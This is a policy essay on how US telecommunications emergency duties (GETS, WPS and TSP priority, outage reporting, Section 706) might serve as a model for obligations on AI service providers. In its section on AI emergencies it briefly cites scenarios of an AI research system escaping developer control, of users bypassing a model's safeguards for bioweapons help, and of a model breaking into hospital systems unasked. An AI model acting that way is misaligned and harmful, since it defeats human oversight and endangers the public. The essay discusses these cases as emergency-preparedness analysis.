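# Telecommunications emergency obligations as a template for AI service providers

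## How emergency duties for communications companies arose, and why AI providers are compared with them

Telecommunications emergency obligations are the duties that telephone, mobile and network companies in the United States take on, mostly in advance, for times when a disaster, an attack or a breakdown threatens communications. Officials call the communications they want to protect national security and emergency preparedness (NS/EP) communications. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Executive Policy* (1990) applies this label to services that people use to prepare for or manage any event that could injure people or damage property, including a purely local one such as a flood in one county. Researchers and legislators now ask whether similar duties would suit AI service providers, the companies that run AI models on their own or rented computers and let others use the models through an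 app or a programming interface.

The existing duties fall into four groups, of which priority for some users is the most developed. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), runs three priority programs. The Government Emergency Telecommunications Service and the Wireless Priority Service help approved users' calls get through congested landline and mobile networks. Telecommunications Service Priority puts enrolled circuits, such as a hospital's or a military base's, first for installation and repair. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates these companies, says in its order *Review of Rules and Requirements For Priority Services* (2022) that common carriers must provide circuit priority, mobile companies may choose whether to offer wireless priority, and the landline calling service rests on contracts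 alone.

Carriers must report large outages to the FCC, and in a disaster the FCC can also start collecting regular status reports from carriers in the affected area. Officials use these reports to see what is down and, over the years, to learn what tends to go wrong.

Mutual aid means carriers help one another. FCC rules require mobile carriers to arrange roaming and assistance before a disaster, so a customer whose network is down can use a rival's. Local landline companies have their own mutual aid agreement.

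Presidential control is the oldest and bluntest of the four. Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the President order priority for essential messages, close stations or take over facilities during war. Its powers over radio also apply in a wider range of emergencies.

### From the missile crisis to the present rules

The usual account starts with the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962. The National Communications System, the federal body that grew out of the crisis, wrote in *Program Information*, a short history, that the American and Soviet governments, NATO and other heads of state all had communication problems at the time. In an anniversary booklet, it also blamed a breakdown in the communication lines between the two superpowers for dangerously prolonging the crisis.

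The agency has reasons to trace its origins to the Cuban missile crisis, but the records complicate that account. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, laid out the new system in a White House memorandum, *Establishment of the National Communications System* (July 11, 1963). For the requirements, he cited a task group's report on the communications that would have to survive for the President and top civilian leaders. That report is dated August 20, 1962, two months before the crisis. The crisis probably sped up work that had already begun as part of nuclear planning.

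The system Kennedy created was mostly a way to link the government's own long-distance lines. He made the Secretary of Defense its executive agent, with authority to reallocate circuits and arrange their restoration by priority. His memorandum mentions private companies as a source of extra capacity in emergencies and war.

Communications companies became central to emergency planning in 1984. An antitrust settlement had just broken up AT&T, which had run most of the country's telephone service, so officials who wanted lines restored now had to deal with several companies. The industry proposed a joint center with government, according to CISA's page *National Coordinating Center for Communications*. Ronald Reagan ordered one in *Executive Order 12472* (Federal Register, 1984). He also expanded the National Communications System from six member agencies to 22, and separated the President's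 wartime powers from agencies' planning for crises in which those powers are unavailable. The Attorney General was to check the plans against antitrust law, a sensible precaution when competitors work together.

The FCC added its rules for circuit priority in 1988 and for wireless priority in 2000. In 2012 Barack Obama signed Executive Order 13618, *Assignment of National Security and Emergency Preparedness Communications Functions* (Federal Register, 2012), which revoked Reagan's order and dissolved the National Communications System but kept its programs. In June 2026, parts of the Code of Federal Regulations still cited Reagan's order as national policy and defined the dissolved system as if it existed.

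### Who does what now

The White House sets policy and settles disputes between departments. Its Office of Science and Technology Policy advises the President on which radio spectrum and wired communications to prioritize. In December 2020, Donald Trump delegated most of the Section 706 powers to that office's director (Executive Office of the President, *Governance and Integration of Federal Mission Resilience*, 2020). The director can use them only once the President has formally invoked them.

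DHS, mostly through CISA, runs the priority programs, leads the restoration of communications after a disaster and must maintain the joint center with industry. The FCC writes the rules that bind carriers, collects outage information and passes it to DHS. The Defense Department is responsible for presidential and nuclear command communications.

Rules change slowly under this division. CISA runs the priority programs but cannot rewrite the FCC's rules for them. When DHS wanted changes, a Commerce Department agency petitioned the FCC on its behalf in July 2018 and again in July 2019. The FCC proposed new rules in July 2020 and adopted them in May 2022, replacing rules written for circuit-switched telephone networks. The process took nearly four years from the first petition, which is long even for telephones and would span several generations of AI models.

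Agencies and carriers meet at the National Coordinating Center for Communications, which Reagan ordered created in 1984. Its watch staff continuously monitor incidents, from hurricanes to terrorist attacks, and in an emergency they lead the federal effort to restore communications. CISA says those that routinely share information there include 11 federal agencies and more than 60 communications and information technology companies. Since 2000 the center has also been the industry's official clearinghouse for warnings about threats and vulnerabilities.

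Its current condition is harder to judge. The duty to maintain it remains, because Trump's 2020 order left that part of Obama's order in place. CISA has merged parts of it into a single operations hub, according to HSToday's *Introducing CISA Central*. The agency itself has shrunk. Montgomery (2026), a retired rear admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, told a House subcommittee in April that CISA, by its own assessment, had a 40 percent vacancy rate in key mission areas. Montgomery also said the President's budget proposed cutting another $707 million. The same budget would shift responsibility for some emergency communications programs to the states, according to The Next Web's *Trump’s FY27 budget would cut $700M from CISA and kill election security*.

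The loss of trust matters most for a joint center. In 2025 DHS suspended the advisory council that had given companies legal protection when they discussed their weaknesses with officials. Montgomery recounted that industry leaders then canceled meetings and refused to share a cyber working group's findings. He openly criticizes the cuts, but carriers have also been making their own arrangements. In May 2026 eight of the largest founded a separate center for sharing cybersecurity information, according to AT&T's *Eight Leading U.S. Communications Firms Form C2 ISAC to Strengthen Cybersecurity Collaboration* (2026). They present it as building on the old center. However, its initial board consists entirely of the companies' own security chiefs, and it deals with cyber threats, not storm damage or repair priorities.

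The National Coordinating Center is most likely still operating, with a weaker agency supporting it. Anyone who proposes giving the same office responsibility for AI emergencies should first check how many staff it has.

### How an AI service reaches its users

AI providers are compared with communications companies because in both industries a few private companies run a service that many people and organizations build on, and one company's failure affects people who never dealt with it. How similar the two are depends on how the AI service gets from the model to the user.

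The model is a very large file of trained parameters, or weights. Running it to answer requests, which engineers call inference, requires loading the weights onto specialized chips in a data center. Some AI service providers own their data centers, and others rent from a cloud host. The provider offers the running model through its own app or through a programming interface that other companies' software can send requests to. If a maker of hospital software builds a product on that interface, the nurse who uses the product is the end user and may not know which model is behind it. The AI provider may know just as little about the nurse, because the account it sees is the software maker's.

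An AI service can fail when any of the systems it depends on fails. In October 2025 an internal fault in the domain name service, which turns names into network addresses, hit one region of Amazon Web Services. Montgomery attributes the fault to a simple misconfiguration and lists Venmo, Snapchat, Coinbase, AT&T, Delta and Signal among the services it disrupted. In March 2026 Iran attacked two of Amazon's data centers in the Middle East with drones, and the second strike cut off millions of people in Dubai and Abu Dhabi from transportation, food delivery and financial services. An AI model that depended on an affected site and had no capacity elsewhere would have gone down too. Montgomery reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold 63 percent of the cloud market.

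An AI service can also fail while all its machines are working. The provider might release a faulty update, tighten a filter until the model refuses ordinary medical questions, or suspend the software maker's account by mistake. All of these failures look the same to the nurse. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, made a similar point in November 2026, after a run of disruptions that included a nationwide halt to flights, a global Microsoft Outlook outage and slowdowns at banks. Officials had found no sign of malicious cyber activity behind the flight halt, and Andersen said that "people just care about the outcomes" (Starks, 2026, *Cyberattack or no, parade of tech outages highlight need for resilient systems*).

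The comparison with telephone companies fails on how harm arises, because a telephone company carries what its callers say, while an AI provider's systems produce words or computer code and sometimes take actions in other systems. Harm can therefore come from the model's own behavior, from whatever a business customer has connected it to, or from what a user asks it to do, even when the network is running perfectly.

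### Two different emergencies

People often use "AI emergency" to mean two different situations that call for opposite measures. In one, the service stops when people need it, as when a hospital loses its software during a hurricane. The remedy is to restore the service quickly, starting with the most important users. In the other, the service runs and causes harm, as when a model helps an attacker break into the hospital's systems or breaks in without being asked. The remedy is then to restrict the model or turn it off.

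Emergency duties in telecommunications law deal almost entirely with outages and congestion. Priority programs, outage reports and mutual aid are all based on the assumption that the service is beneficial and that harm comes from losing it. Section 706 is the exception, because it lets the President close stations as well as give essential messages priority.

Turning off a harmful model also causes an outage for everyone who relied on it, including any hospital that had arranged priority access. Mutual aid could then matter a good deal, since the hospital would need a different model rather than another copy of the same one. Outage reporting would be easier to extend to harm than the other duties, because providers could report what a model did as well as how long it was down. The measure would have to change, though, because the FCC counts user-minutes (the number of users potentially affected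 multiplied by the length of the outage), and that figure is zero for a model that never stopped.

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, argued early on for settling who has authority before an AI emergency arrives. Their scenarios all concern harm from AI that is running. In one, a company automates its own AI research and loses control of the result. In another, a foreign state steals the weights of a powerful model. In a third, users bypass the safeguards of a publicly released model and use it to help make biological weapons. For each scenario, they asked whether the federal government would detect the danger and inform the right officials, and whether those officials could act.

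They found gaps at every stage of reporting a warning. Under the federal reporting requirements of the time, a developer that noticed an alarming ability outside a formal safety test had no duty to tell anyone. A government staffer who received a warning might not know where to send it, and a senior official might not see why it mattered. Their ten recommendations include regular interviews with developers' employees, a hotline with specialist staff, inspectors inside the companies, regular drills and a clear division of work among agencies. They also want written plans with agreed triggers and the contact details of officials at AI companies and computing providers. The case for doing this early is that an emergency would leave little time. In the loss-of-control scenario, they would have the government halt development, secure the weights and convene experts within 48 hours, which is possible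 only if somebody already knows who may give the order.

Wasil and colleagues took their models from pandemic preparedness, nuclear inspection, aviation and counter-terrorism. They were not trying to copy telephone regulation, but a contact list, rehearsals and agreed roles are much of what the National Coordinating Center was meant to provide for communications.

The paper presents its scenarios as plausible but doesn't estimate how likely they are, so they prove little. A reader who doubts that AI will rapidly speed up AI research will find the first one less persuasive. The advice on plans and agency roles is still reasonable if that doubt is justified, because it takes few resources to follow and would help in milder emergencies too. A more serious limit, which follows from the paper's own analysis, is that leaked weights cannot be "unreleased", so its discussion of the theft and biological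 weapons scenarios shifts from response to prevention.

### Five questions for each duty

Telephone rules are based on many assumptions about networks that may not be true of AI services. Five questions make these assumptions explicit, and a duty that fails any one of them needs to be redesigned before it is applied to an AI provider.

1. Can anyone measure the service and its failure? A dead circuit is plainly dead, and a carrier can estimate how many people it served. A model can answer every request on time and answer badly.

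2. Can the provider tell who should get different treatment? Carriers know which circuits have a priority assignment, and a wireless priority user enters a code before each call. The nurse's request reaches the AI provider under a software company's account, mixed in with requests from clinics, insurers and people testing the product.

3. Can the provider carry out the duty? A carrier can send a crew to its own cable. An AI provider on rented machines cannot repair its host's data center, and in a crisis there may be no spare chips to rent elsewhere.

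4. Does the duty still work if the model runs elsewhere? Anyone with suitable computers can run an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are free to download, without its developer. That helps in an outage, since a hospital with its own copy can carry on while the cloud is down. If the model is dangerous, the same copy is beyond the reach of any order to the developer.

5. What happens if someone misuses the power? Priority for one user means a wait for another, and federal law forbids common carriers to give unreasonable preferences. The FCC wrote its priority rules partly so that carriers could favor emergency users without breaking that law. Control over an AI service raises the stakes, because whoever holds it might change what the answers say as well as decide who gets them.

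## How priority calling and priority repair work

In an emergency, a phone call can fail because too many people are using the network at once or because part of the network is broken. Two federal programs, the Government Emergency Telecommunications Service (GETS) and the Wireless Priority Service (WPS), deal with congestion, and a third, Telecommunications Service Priority (TSP), deals with damage.

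### A GETS call

Suppose the operations manager of a water utility needs to reach the state emergency office after an earthquake, when the phone network is congested. The manager can use GETS if the utility has enrolled. Eligibility depends on the work people do, and they need not be government employees. According to CISA's *Government Emergency Telecommunications Service Frequently Asked Questions* (2023), an organization qualifies if it has an essential mission in national security, the national economy, public health or safety. Such organizations exist in all 16 of the government's critical infrastructure sectors, from dams to banks. CISA wants their chief executives and field technicians to have access, along with every firefighter and police officer. A contact person at the utility handles enrollment, and the manager receives a card with an access number and a personal identification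 number (PIN).

The manager dials the access number from any ordinary phone, then enters the PIN and the number of the emergency office. The network sends the call to a long-distance carrier (AT&T, T-Mobile or Verizon), which checks the PIN. If that carrier is down, the call goes to another. If the system that checks PINs fails, GETS calls go through anyway. The designers evidently decided that letting a few unauthorized calls through would do less harm than blocking every emergency user.

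Once the carrier accepts the PIN, the call has priority. GETS calls are exempt from the restrictions that carriers place on traffic during heavy congestion to protect their networks. If no line is free, the call can wait up to 30 seconds for one. The manager may hear only silence during this time. The FCC's *The Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Reminds Enrolled Users* (2026) mentioned this as Winter Storm Fern approached in January, so that people would not hang up too early. The recipient's phone rings as usual, with no sign that the call has priority.

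CISA's design target is to complete 90 percent of GETS calls when call volume is eight times the network's normal capacity. GETS can't help a caller who has no dial tone, and on international calls the priority covers only the American part of the route. The service is free to users, and CISA pays carriers 7 to 10 cents a minute for most calls within North America.

### A WPS call

A GETS call from a mobile phone has no priority until it reaches the landline network, so if the cell tower is crowded, it may never reach it. WPS gives the call priority on the cellular network. The user dials *272 and then the destination number, with no PIN because the carrier has already activated the service on that phone. People who have both services can use them together on one call, and a free app does the dialing.

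In 2022 the FCC dropped its requirement that users enter a code for each call, because entering it slowed them down in emergencies. AT&T had wanted to keep the code so that priority would carry over reliably between networks, and CISA still tells users to dial it. The FCC also made clear that carriers may give priority to the signals a phone exchanges with the network before any call begins. Without this priority, a congested network might not register the phone.

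Neither service helps with 911 calls. CISA warns that dialing *272 before 911 has no benefit and prevents the emergency operator from receiving location information.

Every WPS user belongs to one of five categories, which CISA's *Wireless Priority Service (WPS)* lists from highest to lowest:

1. The President, other executive leaders and policy makers
2. Military commanders and people directing the response to a disaster
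3. Police, health officials and others who protect public safety
4. Staff of utilities, public services and welfare agencies, and those who protect critical infrastructure
5. People working on recovery after a disaster

Callers in all five categories go ahead of ordinary callers. Carriers rank WPS users against one another only in extreme congestion, so a utility worker in category 4 usually gets the same treatment as a general in category 2. Under the technical standard for priority service on mobile networks, which iTecSpec's *High level requirements* reproduces, a network that has no room for a priority call puts it in a queue. The network serves the queue by priority level, and by order of arrival within each level, so a new level 1 call goes ahead of a waiting level 3 call. If a call waits too long, the network handles it as an ordinary call.

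DHS decides who belongs in which category. The FCC's old criteria mentioned only "key personnel" and people in "leadership positions", but DHS was already admitting hospital and bank staff who did not clearly fit those descriptions. The FCC rewrote the criteria in 2022 to match DHS's practice.

### Queueing and preemption

A priority caller in a queue gets the next channel that comes free. Callers already on the line can finish, but other people trying to connect have a harder time getting through. Preemption is harsher because the network ends or degrades a call in progress to make room.

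Before 2022, the FCC's wireless rules let carriers reorder the queue but did not mention calls in progress. DHS took this to mean that carriers could not preempt those calls, and asked that they be allowed to do so for users at levels 1 and 2. The FCC replied that its rules had never forbidden preemption, and it went beyond the request by letting priority users at any level displace or degrade other people's calls, texts, data and video, except 911 calls. Carriers do not have to offer this, and the FCC left the decision to their contracts with DHS.

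It is unclear how often carriers cut people off. CISA tells the public that WPS calls do not preempt calls in progress. But Verizon tells its government customers that a WPS user can preempt another user "if qualified" and otherwise joins the queue, and T-Mobile advertises both priority access and preemption to agencies that register. Part of the difference may come from marketing, since carriers also sell public safety plans that include preemption and fall outside the WPS rules. An ordinary customer who reads all three descriptions still can't tell whether someone else's emergency call might end theirs.

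The 2022 order also allowed carriers to give priority to data, video and internet-based voice, but CISA has made little use of that permission so far. The best evidence is the *DHS Annual Assessment*, an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office, with facts up to January 2026. CISA had planned to build priority data and video in the second phase of its modernization program. It now expects $18 million a year for that phase over the next five years, down from $25 million. It will therefore start with 5G voice and the signaling that any later data service would need, and it hopes to finish both with the three big carriers by 2030. The rest of the phase is on hold until there is more money, and trial projects stopped in September 2024. CISA's priority service is still mainly for phone calls, although much emergency work now depends on maps, records and images.

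### How many people have priority, and how well it works

WPS had about 155,000 users in the United States and Canada in 2019, according to the *WPS Fact Sheet* (2019). By 2022 the FCC counted more than 606,000 WPS users and more than 330,600 GETS cardholders. CISA added 283,357 WPS users and 51,023 GETS users in 2023. CISA's *2024 Year in Review* reports another 247,862 WPS users and 31,446 GETS users in fiscal year 2024, which took the total past one million. Much of the recent growth comes from a decision to put WPS on every mobile phone the federal government issues to employees and contractors.

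A million people is roughly 0.3 percent of the population, few enough that most networks can give them all priority without anyone else noticing. The share will be much higher in central Washington or around a disaster command post. Priority helps each user less when more people nearby have it, so the five priority levels would matter more in those places than they usually do.

The best figures for a single disaster come from Hurricane Michael, which hit the Florida Panhandle in October 2018. CISA's *DHS Priority Telecommunications Services Help Calls Go Through During Hurricane Season* (2019) reported that 98.51 percent of some 874 GETS calls and 99.54 percent of some 438 WPS calls went through. That works out to 13 failed GETS calls and two failed WPS calls. CISA now gives a success rate of 95 percent for WPS in general.

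These impressive numbers probably leave out the people who were worst off. Michael knocked out mobile service across much of the Panhandle, and FCC staff later criticized some carriers for stalling on repairs. Someone with no signal could not place a WPS call, so their failure to get through would not have been counted. The figures also lack a completion rate for ordinary callers in the same place at the same time, which is needed to measure how much difference priority made.

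Many people also appear to enroll too late. During the response to Michael, CISA rushed out 50 GETS cards and activated WPS on 317 phones. In 2020 it expedited more than 90,000 activations for the COVID-19 response, for users including hospitals, medical researchers and manufacturers. The programs deserve credit for adding people so quickly, but a hospital that needed priority during the pandemic could have signed up the year before.

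### How a line gets TSP priority

Unlike GETS and WPS, which give priority to people, TSP gives priority to lines. CISA's *Telecommunications Service Priority (TSP) Service Vendor Guide* (2025) sets out the process that would apply if, for example, a county hospital wanted the carrier to repair its main line early after a storm.

The hospital first certifies that the line supports an eligible function, in this case public health and safety. It then works out which priority level to request, based partly on that function and partly on how well it looks after its own end of the line, for example by keeping spare equipment. The more it does, the higher the level it can request. This condition is sensible because rushing to repair a line wastes the crew's time if the hospital's equipment doesn't work.

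Because the hospital isn't a federal agency, it needs one to sponsor its request, which CISA's TSP office then reviews. The office aims to process repair priorities within 10 working days, although CISA's *Telecommunications Service Priority (TSP) Frequently Asked Questions* allows it up to 30 days to assign a code. The office handles requests for priority installation immediately.

If the office approves, it issues a 12-character authorization code for that one line. CISA's sample code is TSP0A2M6C-03. The characters before the hyphen identify the line, and the two after it are the priority levels for installation and repair. The 0 means no installation priority, and the 3 means the third of five repair levels.

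The office sends the code to the hospital, which must pass it on to its carrier in a service order. The carrier records the code and confirms this to the office within 45 days. The carrier must also tell any other company whose cables carry part of the line, because that company's repair crews would otherwise not know that the line has priority. CISA checks its records against the carrier's every year and asks the hospital every three years whether it still needs the priority. If the hospital changes carriers, it has to cancel the code and get a new one.

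A mistake at any of these steps could leave the carrier unaware of the priority. CISA advises customers to report a failed line themselves, even if the carrier may have noticed, and to ask whether the carrier's records show the TSP code. If the code is missing, the TSP office can step in, though the line will already be down.

The government charges nothing for TSP. Carriers usually charge a setup fee and a monthly fee for each line with repair priority, and may bill extra for the work itself. Their published tariffs or contracts set the prices. A customer who requests priority installation is also liable for the cost of doing the job faster than usual.

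TSP does not cover the hospital's own telephone equipment or the wiring on its premises, so the hospital needs separate contracts to get those repaired quickly. It also doesn't cover the foreign part of an international line. Before repairing any TSP customer's line, a carrier repairs the lines it owns and uses to run its network, because it can't repair much without them.

A complete list of TSP lines would show an attacker which ones matter most. The FCC therefore tightened the confidentiality rules in 2022, and carriers must now tell the FCC and DHS if anyone tries to compel them to disclose TSP information.

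### What each level requires

Repair priorities run from 1, the highest, to 5. For levels 1 to 3, the carrier must send a crew outside business hours if necessary. For levels 4 and 5, it must do so only when the next business day is more than 24 hours away.

Installation priorities also run from 1 to 5, with an emergency level, E, above them. The carrier must start work on a level E request at once, at any hour, whatever it costs the customer. For the numbered levels, the customer names a date and the carrier must try to meet it.

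The rules once had a different standard for each duty: "best efforts", "as soon as possible" and "as quickly as practicable". Users and carriers argued about what these meant. In 2022 the FCC replaced all of them with "promptly", which it defined as "without delay". CISA's guide still uses some of the older wording, but the FCC's rules prevail where the two differ. Neither gives a deadline in hours. The FCC thought outages vary too much for a fixed deadline. That is reasonable, but it means a hospital can't know in advance how long it will wait.

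When repairs and installations compete, carriers follow a fixed order. Level 1 repairs come first, then level E installations, then repairs at levels 2 to 5, then installations at levels 1 to 5. Lines without TSP priority come last.

### An example

Suppose a storm cuts four lines at 8 p.m. on a Friday. Two other customers need new lines because of it, and the carrier has one crew available. The table shows the order of work.

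| Order | Line | End of code | What the carrier must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Military command line, cut | 01 | Repair it tonight, before anything else |
| 2 | New line for an emergency shelter | E0 | Install it as soon as the first repair is done |
| 3 | Hospital line, cut | 03 | Repair it next, still outside business hours |
| 4 | Bank's payment line, cut | 04 | Repair it over the weekend |
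| 5 | New line for a relief office, due Monday | 20 | Try to install it by Monday |
| 6 | Law firm's line, cut | None | Repair it after the rest |

The bank gets a weekend repair only because the storm hit on a Friday evening, when the next business day is about 60 hours away. If the storm had hit on a Tuesday evening, the next business day would have been 12 hours away, and the carrier could have left the bank's line until morning.

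Carriers have some freedom to depart from this order. If the law firm's line runs through the same cable as the hospital's, repairing the cable restores both, and the law firm gets service back before the bank. The carrier may also move the hospital's traffic to another cable without waiting for the repair. If two hospitals have level 3 lines, the carrier starts with whichever it can fix sooner, and normally finishes one before moving to the other.

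If there is no spare line to the shelter, CISA's guide lets the carrier take over a line that another customer is using, without that customer's consent. The carrier must start with customers who have no TSP priority, and leave enough ordinary service for the public. If those lines aren't enough, it can take lines from TSP customers with lower priority, starting with the lowest. It should try to tell customers who lose service why and for how long. Disputes that the carrier and customer can't settle go to the TSP office, and the FCC has final authority.

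A dialysis clinic that lost its line in the same storm but had never enrolled could not get repair priority on Saturday morning, because CISA must assign that priority before an outage. It could request a new line at level E if it met the stricter criteria for emergencies and someone with authority to spend the money approved. This route does get used, and CISA issued 41 installation priorities during the response to Hurricane Michael, but building a new line is slower than repairing one that was already enrolled.

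If the storm flooded the telephone equipment in the hospital's basement, the carrier could do everything TSP requires and restore the line by midnight, but the hospital would still have no working phones.

### Why TSP is mandatory and WPS is voluntary

Because federal law bans unreasonable preferences, the FCC gave carriers permission to put TSP customers first. It also made TSP compulsory for traditional telephone lines, most likely because a single line often depends on several companies, and the customer's priority would be worthless if one of them declined to honor it. Customers also can't hire a different company to repair a broken line, because only the carrier can fix its own cable.

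WPS raised the same legal worry, but the FCC chose to permit it rather than require it. A mobile carrier that offers WPS must follow the FCC's rules, and DHS arranges the details through contracts that pay the carriers. AT&T (2024) announced a ten-year agreement to provide GETS and WPS, initially worth $146 million. Voluntary participation suits a mobile service better than it would suit repairs, because carriers have to build new features into their networks to offer the service, and an agency can choose a carrier that has them. All three national carriers take part, so paying carriers has at least brought in the largest ones.

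In 2022 most of the industry wanted the FCC to drop its rules for both programs and rely on contracts alone, as GETS does. CISA objected that carriers would lose their legal protection and would then be unlikely to offer priority. The FCC sided with CISA and kept the rules.

CISA also wanted TSP to be mandatory for data, video and internet-based voice. The FCC sided with the industry and refused, because some carriers might not be able to provide it and nobody had worked out what it would cost. That decision may matter more in the long run, because the duty still centers on circuit-switched telephone service, which carriers are retiring along with their copper wires. Unless the FCC reconsiders, hospitals will increasingly depend on lines that carriers are allowed but not required to repair first.

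### What audits and complaints have found

TSP covered about 365,000 lines in 2022. The FCC put the number of organizations at more than 2,000, but it took that figure from a 2015 budget document. CISA added repair priority to another 18,307 lines in 2023.

It is much harder to find out whether TSP lines are restored sooner than others. DHS asked the FCC to make carriers report how long they took to repair and install TSP lines in disaster areas, so that DHS could compare those times with the times for other lines. Carriers objected that the reports would take staff away from repairs and that their systems couldn't always produce the figures. They also warned that some companies might stop filing voluntary disaster reports to avoid the new duty. The FCC rejected the request but encouraged further discussion. The objection about staff is reasonable during a disaster, but it doesn't explain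 why carriers couldn't report a month later.

The FCC concluded that TSP and WPS had both "functioned without major disruption". That is some evidence in their favor, but a program can avoid major disruption without doing much good. The complaints the FCC received were mostly about administration. Until 2022, for instance, a senior official such as an agency head had to approve requests for priority treatment. These officials were often unavailable and knew little about the lines, so requests stalled. The FCC now allows approval by anyone who understands why the line matters, can authorize the spending and manages the organization's telecommunications.

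The calling programs have had more outside scrutiny. The GAO reports that CISA's modernization program met all six of its performance targets for priority voice, and DHS's testers found the latest stage effective but "not cyber resilient". Priority calling runs on the carriers' networks, so anyone who can attack those networks can attack it too. CISA says it has trouble getting enough information about how the carriers protect themselves. It has since added contract terms requiring the three big carriers to rehearse for a cyberattack and attest that they use specific security measures.

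The program depends on contracts, and the same audit found that CISA ended or did not renew eight of them in response to executive actions. One paid for connecting smaller carriers, and when it lapsed CISA lost priority service with 16 regional carriers. Officials told the GAO that rural areas would lose priority calling as a result, including in disaster-prone places such as Puerto Rico, Hawaii and Alaska. The national carriers also offer WPS in those places, so the loss probably affects people whom only a regional carrier can reach. CISA was working on a replacement contract, and the program had lost five of its 13 federal employees.

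## What priority access to AI services would require

An AI service can fail even when every machine is running if too many people use it at the same time. GETS and WPS address the same problem for phone calls, so they are the natural starting point for designing priority access to AI.

### What runs out when an AI service is overloaded

A model writes its answer in tokens, pieces of text about the length of a short word, and each token takes a round of calculation on specialized chips. The chips process many requests together in a batch. Adding requests to the batch serves more people, but each waits longer for the next token.

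Memory is often the tighter limit. The chips have to hold the model's weights and a working record of each conversation in progress, which grows as the conversation does. One request to check a 300-page engineering report can take as much memory as hundreds of short questions. When memory is full, the provider queues or refuses new requests.

Providers also set rate limits, which cap how many requests and tokens each account can send per minute. These limits protect other customers from one customer's surge, but they can cause failures in an emergency. If every hospital that uses the same software logs on after an earthquake, the software maker may hit its limit while the AI provider still has spare chips. Raising the limit in that case is the least disruptive form of priority because it takes no capacity from other customers.

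AI companies already sell the more expensive kinds of priority access. OpenAI and Anthropic have both offered priority tiers, which cost more and give faster or more dependable service at busy times. Both have also offered cheaper batch processing for work that can wait up to a day. Large customers can reserve a fixed amount of capacity and pay for it whether they use it or not. Some governments get separate deployments, which heavy public use can't slow down if they run on their own machines. Until early 2026, Anthropic had the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

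AI providers already have the technical means to rank customers and use them every day, but they rank by payment. A county emergency office on a basic plan therefore waits behind an advertising agency that bought the priority tier.

### From enrollment to a limit on use

A public scheme would first need a test for who qualifies. Under Telecommunications Service Priority (TSP), a line qualifies if it supports an essential function, but that test is too loose for AI. A hospital performs an essential function, but it may use a model to draft billing letters. The test for AI would need to be whether losing the model for an hour would stop the essential work.

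Some of TSP's paperwork would be worth copying. Under the current TSP rules, in the FCC's *Appendix A to Part 64*, an organization that can't find a federal sponsor may apply directly to DHS if it documents its attempts. AI users would need that route because few agencies have experience judging how much a clinic depends on a model. Customers who invoke priority for a new line must also report within 90 days what event prompted them to do so and whether the service met the need. TSP's three-year review would be too slow for AI, because a hospital could change models several times in that period.

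Next, the AI provider has to recognize a priority request when it arrives. The provider usually sees only the software maker's account, so the request would need a tag that the software maker passes along. The Telecommunications Service Priority (TSP) program already requires carriers to pass along priority information. An AI version would place the same duty on the software maker, the AI provider and the cloud host in turn.

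The tag would also need better protection than a GETS PIN, because a thief could attach it to thousands of automated requests a second, far more than the phone calls a stolen PIN allows. GETS lets calls through when its PIN-checking system fails. An AI service could safely do the same for tagged requests only under a strict cap.

Ranking by organization, as WPS does, would work poorly if one hospital sends both urgent and routine requests. A better system would rank tasks and require priority users to send anything that can wait to batch processing. It could also borrow from TSP, which lets a customer arrange different priority levels in advance for a crisis, an attack and the recovery afterward. For example, a relief agency's model for processing aid claims might need only a low rank on the day of a hurricane but a high one two weeks later.

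Priority access may also require preemption, which means interrupting ordinary users' requests to free capacity for priority users. Cutting off a phone call ends it, but an AI provider can pause a request, clear its working memory and redo the lost calculation later, so the user sees a delay. The provider can also move ordinary users to a smaller model or shorten their answers. Pausing is riskier when the model is operating other software, because it may have canceled an old delivery order and not yet placed the new one. A sensible rule would hold back new ordinary requests first, then pause conversations, and interrupt work in other systems only at a point where it can safely resume.

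The last requirement is a limit on how much priority anyone can use. This limit can be loose for telephone services, but it needs to be tighter for AI services.

### An illustrative example

Suppose a service can answer 1,000 requests a second and receives 1,500. All requests are the same size, and the service refuses any it can't answer.

| Priority requests per second | Priority requests that succeed | Capacity left for the rest | Other requests | Other requests that succeed |
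|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None sent | 1,000 | 1,500 | 67% |
| 30 | 100% | 970 | 1,470 | 66% |
| 400 | 100% | 600 | 1,100 | 54.5% |

With 30 priority requests, all of them get through and the public barely notices. With 400, nearly half of the public's requests fail. Above 1,000, the public gets no service and some priority requests start to fail too.

Telephone priority stays near the second row because a person makes one call at a time. A million WPS users can place at most a million calls at once, and they rarely all want to. AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out a task in many steps, have no such limit. An agent sends a new request after acting on each answer, and one employee can run dozens of agents. In the example, 1,800 officials who each type one question a minute would produce 30 requests a second. Just 200 officials would produce 400 requests a second if each ran a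 group of agents that together sent two a second.

Refusing requests adds to the load because software commonly resends them automatically, so many of the 500 requests that fail in one second return in the next. People also redial when a call fails, but they eventually give up.

Agents' requests also tend to be longer, because they include documents and a record of earlier steps. If each of the 30 priority requests took as much capacity as ten ordinary ones, they would use 300 of the 1,000 units, and only 48 percent of the other requests would succeed. The public would be worse off than with 400 ordinary-sized priority requests. A cap therefore has to limit the amount of computing used, because limiting the number of users or requests would miss most of the burden.

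Suppose the scheme reserves at most a tenth of capacity for priority users and makes any priority requests above that compete with everyone else's. When 400 priority requests arrive, 100 are certain to succeed and the other 300 have a 64 percent chance. About 73 percent of the priority requests succeed, compared with 67 percent if nobody had priority. The cap protects the public well, but emergency users gain very little unless somebody has already decided which 100 requests matter most. Ranking would therefore matter far more in an AI scheme than in WPS, where carriers seldom need it.

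### What TSP could already protect

Telecommunications Service Priority could cover some of the communications lines that feed an AI data center. The provider or its cloud host would have to apply in the usual way.

The carrier could still refuse, because TSP is voluntary for data services and a data center's lines carry data. Large cloud companies also own some of their fiber. The rules cover such private lines mainly where they connect to a carrier's line that already has priority, or where the users make special arrangements.

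Even read literally, the rules would not require AI providers to do anything, but they might allow them to offer priority voluntarily. Any provider of internet-based services has this option, and the rules define these services as "services and applications that feature digital communications capabilities", which sounds a lot like a chatbot. However, the FCC was almost certainly thinking of internet calling and video. CISA also defines the services that TSP covers as the sending and receiving of information, whereas a model produces the information.

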